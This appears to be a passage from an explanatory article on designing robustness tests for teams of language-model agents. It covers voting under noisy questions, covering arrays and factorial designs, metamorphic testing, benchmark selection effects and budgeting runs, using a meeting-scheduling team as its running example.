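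Averaged over models and question sets, accuracy rose from 65.8 percent with one agent to 77.4 percent with 25. Most of the gain came from the first five agents, and adding more than ten helped little. For most models, voting almost closed the accuracy gap between clean questions and those with light punctuation. But the Wikipedia spelling mistakes lowered accuracy by about 8 percent regardless of the number of agents. Even with 25 agents, these mistakes typically turned more than a tenth of correct answers into wrong ones.

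A calculation shows why voting can remove one disturbance but not another. Suppose agents answer a question independently, each with the same chance of being correct, and all the wrong votes go to one answer. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the group loses when noise lowers each agent's chance of being correct.

| Each agent's chance, clean and noisy | Loss with 1 agent | Loss with 5 agents | Loss with 25 agents |
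|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 falls to 0.7 | 20 | 15 | 2 |
| 0.7 falls to 0.4 | 30 | 52 | 83 |

When most agents still answer correctly, voting removes almost all of the damage from noise, but if the noise makes the wrong answer more likely than the right one, voting increases the damage because every copy receives the same misleading question. A benchmark contains questions of both kinds, so the average gap can stay the same while the losses on individual questions change greatly. Alavi and colleagues found that the gap persisted most on the hardest questions, where each agent's chance of answering correctly is more likely to be near or below one half.

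The study saved many runs by collecting 25 answers per question once and regrouping them to form smaller groups. This gave five separate groups of five but only one group each of 15, 20 and 25, so the results for these large groups have no measured spread. Regrouping also works only for agents that never communicate. A team of five that negotiates, for example, has to be run together.

### Why mixed teams gain more than identical ones

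*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of identical agents with mixed teams on seven reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. The teams had two to 16 agents and used three small models, Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Agents in the mixed teams differed in persona (an instruction such as "You are an expert mathematician"), model or both. The table shows the results for voting.

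| Team | Agents needed to match 16 identical ones | Best accuracy at any size (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Identical agents | 16 | 65.5 |
| Different personas | 8 | 66.0 |
| Different models | 4 | 71.5 |
| Different models and personas | 2 | 76.9 |

Teams that debated for four rounds showed nearly the same pattern. But the comparison favours the mixed teams, because the score for identical agents is an average over three teams, one for each model. If those teams had scored 80, 60 and 56 percent, a mixed team that scored 76.9 percent would have beaten their average but not the best of them. The result for two agents also depends on how the vote breaks ties.

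The performance of identical agents levels off because their errors are correlated. As with repeated runs of one task, N agents whose errors have correlation ρ are equivalent to only N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, which can never exceed 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.5, 16 agents are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, and adding more never brings the total above 2. With ρ = 0.1, two agents are already equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and 16 to 6.4. These correlations are invented, and the formula applies to averages, which are not exactly the same as votes, but the example shows how two different agents can match 16 similar ones.

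Yang and colleagues call each independent source of evidence in the agents' answers an effective channel. If each new channel has a chance α of supplying evidence that is still missing, K channels leave at most a share (1 − α)^K of the original uncertainty about the answer. With α = 0.3, two channels leave at most 49 percent and six leave at most 12 percent. This result assumes that channels supply evidence independently of each other, which may not hold for real agents.

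To estimate K without knowing the right answers, they measured how similar the agents' written reasoning was. The estimate is 1 if all the texts are alike and N if they have nothing in common. When agents voted on a set of science questions, the estimate was 1.20 for identical agents and 1.52 for agents with different models and personas, while accuracy rose from 81.3 to 87.5 percent. But different personas alone raised the estimate by 0.15 and accuracy by only 0.2 points, whereas different models raised the estimate by 0.04 and accuracy by 2.5 points. Personas apparently changed what the agents wrote more than which mistakes they made. A tester who knows the answers should measure directly how often two agents fail on the same question.

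These results concern accuracy on clean questions, while the study of noisy questions used only teams of identical agents. Neither shows whether a mixed team loses less accuracy when the input contains errors. It might, if different models fail on different spelling mistakes. A test would need to run a mixed team and an identical team of each model on both clean and noisy questions, then compare the mixed team with the strongest identical team.

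A mixture of models that helps a voting group may not help a team that has to agree on a plan, and could even harm it. Agents that vote separately don't need shared conventions, so different habits can only make their errors less alike. Assistants that negotiate a meeting have to understand each other, and such differences may cause the failures in the invented cross-play example.

### Team sizes in tests and in use

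The noisy mathematics study tested voting groups of up to 50 agents in an extra experiment and found almost no change beyond 25. For teams that had to communicate, Silo-Bench tested up to 100 agents, while Kim and colleagues mostly used three or four. Moonshot gives a figure of 300 sub-agents for Kimi K2.6, three times as many as in Silo-Bench's largest team.

A company usually runs many more agents at once than it has in any one team, because most of them work on unrelated tasks and never exchange messages. Many runs of a five-agent test represent a thousand separate groups of five better than one test with 5,000 agents does. But if all the groups use the same model and calendar service, a faulty update can affect every group at once, and a test that runs one group at a time will not show how many fail on the same day.

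## How to choose which conditions to test

A company may want to test its meeting team with hurried requests, hidden calendars, a faulty tool and an unfamiliar partner, but it can rarely run every combination. The tester can narrow the choice in six steps: list the factors and their levels, decide for each level whether the correct outcome should stay the same or change, generate instances, check a sample by hand, choose the combinations to run, and hold back some instances and conditions for a final test.

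Logs of ordinary use are a good place to find factors, because they record how people phrase requests and how often tools fail. Each factor's levels should range from the baseline to a condition harsh enough to make a fragile team fail. The table lists four factors with three levels each.

| Factor | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Correct outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Complete | Hurried, with typing errors | Doesn't say which client call | Changes at level 2: ask, then book |
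| Share of teammates' calendars an assistant can see | All | Half | None | Stays |
| Calendar calls that fail | 0% | 10% | 20% | Stays |
| Partner model | Same as the others | Older model from the same company | Model from another company | Stays |

A simulated requester answers the team's question about the client call. A team that books without asking fails, even if it guesses the right call. The other factors leave the right slot unchanged only up to a point. An assistant can retry a failed calendar request, but if a calendar stays unavailable for the whole run, the correct outcome is to report the problem.

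Combining levels can also change the correct outcome. If one person's calendar shows which client call is meant, an assistant that can see it has no reason to ask. The tester has to keep that detail out of every calendar or define the correct outcome separately for each combination.

### Generating instances and checking them

A generator starts from a seed, a number that fixes all its random choices. The same seed and program version always produce the same test instance, so other researchers can rebuild it without downloading it. The generator can usually compute the correct answer too, as it does in the meeting task by Chu and colleagues and the number tasks in Silo-Bench.

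Meeting scheduling can be written as a distributed constraint optimisation problem, a form that researchers used long before language models. *Colosseum* (2026) defines such a problem by its agents, its variables, a finite list of values for each variable, and functions that rate combinations of values. Exactly one agent controls each variable. In the meeting example, each assistant controls the slot it accepts. The functions give a higher rating when all five assistants choose the same slot and a lower rating when a slot clashes with an appointment.

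In *CoLLAB*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein turned this form into a framework for building test environments, with instructions and messages in ordinary language. Testers can scale an environment by changing how it presents the problem, how complex the decisions are, how many agents take part and how they interact with the environment. Mahmud and colleagues built three environments and compared language-model agents with established solvers. If a team of ten scores lower than a team of five, a tester can use the solver's results to check whether the larger problem also had a worse best solution.

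*CalBench* (2026) applies the same approach to calendars that fill up gradually. Meetings arrive one at a time, and a late one may require the team to move an earlier one. The benchmark compares the team's schedule with the best schedule a program with full information can find, and with the results of simpler programs that negotiate without language models.

A solver works on the formal problem, while the agents read a text description of it, and the two may differ. In a colouring task from *Distributed Multi-Agent Coordination Using Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025), each agent reads in plain language which teammates' colours it should match and which it should avoid. If a template used "match" where the formal problem required "avoid", the solver would solve a different problem from the one the agents read, and agents that followed the text would fail every instance from that template.

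A human checker therefore has to solve a sample of instances without looking at the answers. If the checker finds no faults in 30 random instances, up to about 10 percent of all instances could still be faulty, at 95 percent confidence. With 100 instances, the limit falls to 3 percent. The sample should include every level of every factor, because a fault may occur only in the hurried wording or only with half the calendars hidden. The checker should also give the scoring program some wrong answers, such as a slot that suits only four people, and confirm that it rejects them.

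For Gaia2, Froger and colleagues had independent annotators review each scenario in several rounds, used a program to enforce rules on the structure of the event graphs, and ran a baseline agent to calibrate difficulty. Calibration matters for generated tasks too, because a setting that looks harder to a person may not be harder for a model. In MASBench, easy calendar instances have more common slots than hard ones. The table shows the percentage of meetings that teams scheduled, with 100 instances of each kind.

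| Model | Free negotiation, easy | Free negotiation, hard | Memory and message rules, easy | Memory and message rules, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 1 | 1 | 52 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 19 | 15 | 78 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 29 | 16 | 74 | 52 |
| Qwen-Plus | 16 | 11 | 69 | 58 |

The number of common slots clearly affects difficulty once a team has enough structure to succeed often. In free negotiation, most teams did so badly that the number of slots made little difference. A tester who calibrated the generator only with GPT-5-nano in free negotiation would have concluded that it had no effect. Chu and colleagues warn that larger maps in their grid game do not necessarily lower scores, because those maps contain more agents and more resources. In *CUBE*, where agents push blocks on a grid, the tester can change the number of agents, the size of the grid and the arrangement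 of the blocks one at a time to see which makes the task harder.

### Nine conditions instead of 81

Four factors with three levels each make 3⁴ = 81 conditions. The nine conditions below include every combination of levels for any two factors. Each digit of a condition's code gives the level of one factor, in column order.

| Code | Wording | Teammates' calendars visible | Failed calls | Partner |
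|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | Complete | All | 0% | Same model |
| 0112 | Complete | Half | 10% | Other company |
| 0221 | Complete | None | 20% | Older model |
| 1011 | Hurried | All | 10% | Older model |
| 1120 | Hurried | Half | 20% | Same model |
| 1202 | Hurried | None | 0% | Other company |
| 2022 | Detail missing | All | 20% | Other company |
| 2101 | Detail missing | Half | 0% | Older model |
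| 2210 | Detail missing | None | 10% | Same model |

Four factors form six pairs, each with nine combinations of levels, so there are 54 combinations to cover. Each condition contains six of them, and the nine conditions cover all 54 exactly once. Fewer conditions could not cover them all, because wording and visibility alone have nine combinations. Kuhn, Lei and Kacker, in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, call this pairwise testing, and the list of conditions is a covering array.

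The case for testing pairs comes from research on ordinary software by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, studies from 1999 to 2004 found that one or two parameters caused most failures and that all or nearly all failures involved six or fewer. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) describes a failure that occurred only when an altitude setting was 0 metres and a flow rate was below 2.2 litres per minute. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports that, for one web server, single values caused about 40 percent of failures, pairs of values caused another 30 percent, and combinations of three or fewer values accounted for almost 90 percent in total.

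These figures may not carry over to teams of language models. The flow-rate failure occurs whenever both conditions hold, so one test reveals it. But a bad combination might only lower a meeting team's success rate from 80 to 60 percent, which a tester can't detect without running many instances of that condition. Agents may also fail because several small difficulties add up, and the nine conditions contain only 36 of the 108 combinations of levels from three different factors. Covering all 108 takes at least 27 conditions.

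A covering array can find a harmful pair, but a tester who compares its averages can blame the wrong cause. Suppose the team schedules 80 percent of meetings in eight of the conditions and 20 percent in 1202, because hurried requests cause trouble when assistants can't see each other's calendars. The three conditions without tool faults (0000, 1202 and 2101) average 60 percent. The averages at fault rates of 10 and 20 percent are both 80 percent. A tester who compared only these averages would conclude that tool faults help the team.

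To find the real cause, the tester can run four more conditions, each changing one factor of 1202: 0202, 1002, 1212 and 1200. In this example, the score returns to 80 percent with the complete wording (0202) or with all calendars visible (1002), but stays at 20 percent when the fault rate (1212) or the partner (1200) changes. The cause is therefore the combination of wording and visibility.

### Measuring the effect of each factor

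Agricultural and industrial researchers developed designs for a different purpose, which is to estimate how much each factor changes the result on average. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2012), in *Combinatorial Testing*, describe how covering arrays evolved from this work. For four factors at two levels, one such design uses half of the 16 possible conditions:

0000, 0011, 0101, 0110, 1001, 1010, 1100, 1111

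Level 0 is the baseline and level 1 is the harsher setting. For wording, level 1 would be the hurried request, so that the correct outcome stays the same in all eight conditions. The main effect of a factor is the average score in the four conditions where it is at level 1, minus the average in the four where it is at level 0.

An interaction means that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another, as when hurried wording does harm only if calendars are hidden. In the eight-condition design, all four combinations of wording and visibility occur once with each partner. The harmful combination therefore lowers both partners' averages equally, and the estimated effect of the partner stays correct. In the nine-condition design, different partners occur with different combinations. The three conditions with the same partner model have wording and visibility levels 00, 11 and 22, while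 the three with a partner from another company have 01, 12 and 20. If 12 is the harmful combination, it lowers the average only for the partner from another company, so the drop looks like an effect of the partner.

The eight conditions still can't identify every interaction. Wording and visibility have the same level only in 0000, 0011, 1100 and 1111, and so do fault rate and partner, so the tester can't distinguish an interaction between wording and visibility from one between fault rate and partner. A combined effect of three factors can also distort the main effect of the fourth. Separating these effects would require all 16 conditions. With only two levels per factor, the design also can't show whether a 10 percent fault rate causes most of the harm that a 20 percent rate does.

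In return, it uses runs efficiently, because every run helps to estimate every main effect. With 100 instances, one run per condition and the within-task variance of 0.088 used earlier, run-to-run variation adds a standard error of about 2.1 points to each main effect. Comparing the baseline with four single changes would take 500 runs instead of 800, but the standard error for each change would be 4.2 points. Reducing it to 2.1 would take four runs of each instance per condition, or 2,000 runs. This approach would also measure each factor's effect only when the others are at baseline.

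*DPBench* tests agents on a classic computer science problem. Several philosophers sit around a table and share one fork with each neighbour, but each needs two forks to eat. If all of them pick up the fork on the same side, nobody can eat. The benchmark independently varies how agents take their actions, how they can communicate and how many there are, so a tester can see, for example, whether communication helps equally in groups of different sizes. It also includes an agent that acts at random, which shows how often a group would get stuck by chance.

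For the meeting team, the nine-condition design suits a first search for problems across a wide range of settings. The eight-condition design is better once the tester has chosen four changes and wants to know how much each one lowers performance.

### Tests without a known answer

Some tasks have no answer key. If a team researches two suppliers for a week and recommends one, nobody may know which is better. Software testers call the expected output a test oracle. NIST's *Our Research Program* notes that tests normally require one, but that combinatorial methods can find many faults without one.

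Metamorphic testing also works without an answer key. The tester runs the system on two related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related as they should be. The supplier team, for example, should recommend the same company whether the request lists it first or second. If the team always recommends the company listed first, the tester knows something is wrong without knowing which company is better.

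The same method can check generated meetings if the solver might be wrong. Moving every appointment and every limit on the request one hour later should move each valid slot one hour later. Swapping two assistants' names should not change the valid slots. Adding an appointment may remove valid slots but can never create one.

The tester has to choose relations that allow for legitimate differences. If four slots suit everyone, a team may announce Tuesday in one run and Thursday in the next, and both are right. The tester should then check that each slot is valid, rather than that the two are identical. Even where the answers should match, ordinary variation between runs will produce some violations, so the tester should also run the unchanged request twice for comparison.

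A team of agents can give the same answer after every change of wording or order and still be wrong. For example, a team that reports "no common slot" for every request would pass a test that checks only whether answers stay the same. Testers should therefore include some tasks with known answers.

### Random samples and searches for failures

A tester can draw conditions at random instead of using a fixed design, but nine random conditions out of the 81 would cover only about 36 of the 54 pairs on average. Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications*, point out that any set of tests covers some share of the combinations, so a tester can calculate this share for an existing benchmark and see which combinations it leaves out.

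Random samples are best for estimating how often a system will fail in use, but the probabilities have to match that use. Suppose only 2 percent of real meetings take place while a fifth of calendar calls fail, and the rest have no faults. The tester runs 100 meetings under each condition, and the team fails 40 with faults and 5 without. It has failed 22.5 percent of the test runs, but its expected failure rate in use is

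0.02 × 40% + 0.98 × 5% = 5.7%

Random sampling often misses rare failures. If a team fails in one meeting out of 1,000, a test of 300 random meetings has a 26 percent chance of including at least one failure. If the test finds no failures, the team's true failure rate could still be as high as 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

Adaptive search finds failures faster because it uses earlier results to choose the next test. The tester starts with random cases, keeps those where the team failed or nearly failed, changes one detail of each and runs them again. For example, if agents scheduling a meeting often go wrong when the only time everyone is free starts at 12:00, the search might then concentrate on noon meetings. A single failure may be bad luck, so the tester should repeat each case before counting it as a weakness.

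If 60 of 200 runs in such a search fail, 30 percent is not an estimate of the team's failure rate, because the search is designed to move towards failures. A better search method would have found more of them in the same team. The weighting in the fault-rate example can't correct this, because it requires random instances within each condition. To estimate how much the weakness matters, the tester has to count how often noon is the only option in real calendars, then test the team on a new random sample of such meetings.

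Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, shows how much selection can change a score. Its organisers rejected every question that leading models could answer. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), contributors made over 70,000 attempts and found about 13,000 questions that the models failed to answer, which reviewers then reduced to the final set. At the launch in January 2025, OpenAI's o1 scored highest, at 8.3 percent. The University of Sydney (2026) attributes the low initial scores to this selection. Models had answered about four fifths of the attempted questions, so the 8.3 percent does not measure success on expert questions in general.

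### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind used a milder form of selection for simple questions. In November 2026, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test of 544 prompts in 136 families of four closely related variants. One prompt contains a picture of coffee mugs and the question of how many in front have no steam rising from them. Others test simple arithmetic, following instructions or reasoning about everyday objects.

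The researchers began with errors that people had shared on social media, then wrote new seed prompts, each the question from which they built a family. They ran each candidate four times on five models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. Each question also had to be easy to explain and solvable by ordinary people, and a model's failure on it had to be surprising.

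They then tested 18 models. The best five answered 96 to 98 percent of prompts correctly on a single attempt. The strictest score, family pass^4, requires consistent success across repeated runs and variants. The same five models averaged 85.8 percent on it, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4. Their family pass@4, which measures whether they can succeed at all, was 100 percent. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text.

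The gap is good evidence that a model can solve a simple task and still fail a close variant. It doesn't show how often models fail simple questions in general, because the test excluded questions that all five models answered correctly four times. The selection may also affect models unequally. A question could qualify because Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the smallest Google model in the group, got it wrong, even if the strongest models always got it right.

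Kelly and colleagues left out tools and agent scaffolds to measure the model alone. Their exam therefore doesn't test teams, but its scoring rule would still suit them. A tester could write four versions of one meeting request and count the set as solved only if the team books a valid slot in every run of every version.

Google DeepMind also started a three-week public contest that offers $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). The entries may reveal new weaknesses, but the share that succeed will depend on how skilfully people search.

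### Can a model memorise a generator?

Rabanser and colleagues recommend benchmarks that generate tasks from adjustable settings, partly because agents can't look up the answers to new instances online. In a scheduling test, new calendars also prevent a model from repeating a slot it saw in training. But the model may still learn regularities that all the instances share. If the generator rarely places appointments early in the morning, an assistant can do well by always proposing 07:00. Ellis and colleagues' StarCraft policies also exploited regularities when they won without seeing the enemy.

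Testers can check for memorised instances by publishing some random seeds, with their calendars and answers, and keeping others private. Later models may have been trained on the published instances but not the private ones, so a higher score on the published set suggests memorisation. The scores can also differ by chance or because one set is easier. Testers can measure the difference in difficulty by running a model trained before publication on both sets.

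Comparing scores on public and private instances requires many of each, because the two sets can't be paired task by task. With a success rate of 62.5 percent and one run per instance, detecting a 10-point gap with 80 percent power takes about 370 instances in each set. A benchmark with 20 public and 20 private instances would miss most leaks that cause a gap of this size.

To check whether a model has learned patterns specific to one task generator, the tester would need a second generator, preferably by a different author, that produces the same kind of task in another way. Private seeds aren't enough, because the same program produces both the public and the private tasks. If the two generators' calendars are equally difficult, a much lower score on the second generator's calendars would suggest that the model had relied on patterns in the first's.

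Benchmarks with hand-written questions can also keep some of them private. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025) describes a private set for measuring whether models have overfit to the public questions. Google DeepMind released only about 20 percent of the prompts in Humanity's First Exam. Private questions eventually run out or leak. A generator avoids this problem because it can keep producing instances, so its main weakness is that those instances lack variety.

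For complex work, the scoring criteria have to change with each instance. A generator can fill in templates such as "the report names {supplier} as the cheapest", using the same data it gives the team. This keeps criteria and data consistent, but an error in the generator will appear in both, so a person who checks only whether they agree would miss it.

### How many changes to combine

Rabanser and colleagues want benchmarks with adjustable settings, but in their own experiments they varied only one kind of condition at a time. No run combined reworded instructions with deliberate tool faults, so their results can't reveal a weakness that appears only when both occur together.

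When Froger and colleagues wrote Gaia2's scenarios, they tried combining three or more distinct capabilities in one task, such as searching, resolving an ambiguity and meeting a deadline. These artificial combinations made the tasks unnatural and gave no clear signal, so the team asked annotators to concentrate on one main capability per scenario. Natural tasks still mix skills, since an assistant usually has to search for something before it can meet a deadline.

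The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Froger and colleagues were combining demands within a task's story, whereas Rabanser and colleagues propose changing the environment around the task. Gaia2's own Noise scenarios add such environmental changes to tasks that already require adaptation. For example, a request to schedule a meeting remains natural if the calendar tool fails and one assistant runs on another model, but it becomes contrived if the assistants must also solve a riddle to identify the client.

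The objection about unclear signals does apply to combined settings. When a team fails in condition 0221, the cause could be the hidden calendars, the faults, the older partner or any combination of these. Froger and colleagues published no scores for the scenarios they abandoned, so it's hard to judge how serious the problem was. For the meeting team, testing the four follow-up conditions can identify the cause of a large drop, so it's reasonable to combine environmental settings in a first test while keeping each task to the demands its users would normally make.

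### Dividing 3,000 runs

Suppose the company can afford 3,000 runs. If a team uses 3.75 times as many tokens as one attempt by GPT-6 Astra, which costs $1.10 on average, the runs would cost about $12,400. Longer tasks would cost far more. A scenario in *AgencyBench* (2026) takes about 90 tool calls, a million tokens and several hours on average, so 3,000 runs would use three billion tokens.

The table shows designs that would each use the whole budget. The last column gives the standard error of the drop from the baseline to one other condition. It uses the variances from the earlier example, which are 0.175 for chance variation in the two runs and 0.015 for differences in the effect between tasks.

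| Conditions | Instances | Runs of each | Total runs | Standard error of a drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | 37 | 1 | 2,997 | 7.2 |
| 9 | 333 | 1 | 2,997 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 111 | 3 | 2,997 | 2.6 |
| 9 | 66 | 5 | 2,970 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 300 | 5 | 3,000 | 1.3 |

Testing all 81 conditions leaves too few instances per condition to detect any but a very large drop in performance. Testing two measures the effect of one perturbation precisely but gives no information on the others. With nine conditions, repeats reduce precision only slightly, but a generator can easily produce more instances, so the company can use many instances and few repeats.

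Using all the runs at once would still be unwise, because the first results show where more are needed. The company could divide the runs as follows.

| Stage | Conditions | Instances | Runs of each | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First search | 9 | 100 | 1 | 900 |
| Second run of the baseline | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Cause of the worst drop | 6 | 100 new | 1 | 600 |
| Two other task families | 2 in each family | 100 in each family | 1 | 400 |
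| Final test | 5 | 100 new | 2 | 1,000 |

The second baseline run shows how many results change by chance and reduces the standard error of each drop from 4.4 to 3.8 points. The first search involves eight comparisons with the baseline. If none of the perturbations had an effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5 percent level would be about 34 percent. The third stage therefore repeats the baseline and the worst condition on new instances, together with the four conditions that change one factor at a time.

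The company then checks whether the weakness also occurs in other kinds of work, such as dividing a budget or planning a trip. It runs the baseline and the harmful combination on 100 instances from each of two other task families. That is enough to detect a drop of about 20 points, but it would often miss a drop of 5 points.

After the developers have repaired the team, the final test uses the baseline and four new conditions, which the tester chose from the other 72 before the first search and kept secret. Two runs on each of 100 new instances give a standard error of about 3.2 points for each drop. If the team does well in the nine original conditions but fails in the new ones, the developers have probably fitted their repairs to the test.

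If the first search finds no large drop, the company could use the 600 runs meant for finding its cause to test conditions drawn at random from the 68 that are neither in the first search nor reserved for the final test. Each run would use a new instance. Each condition would get only about nine runs, too few to judge it alone, but together the runs would show whether the team's average score stays as high outside the nine conditions in the first search.
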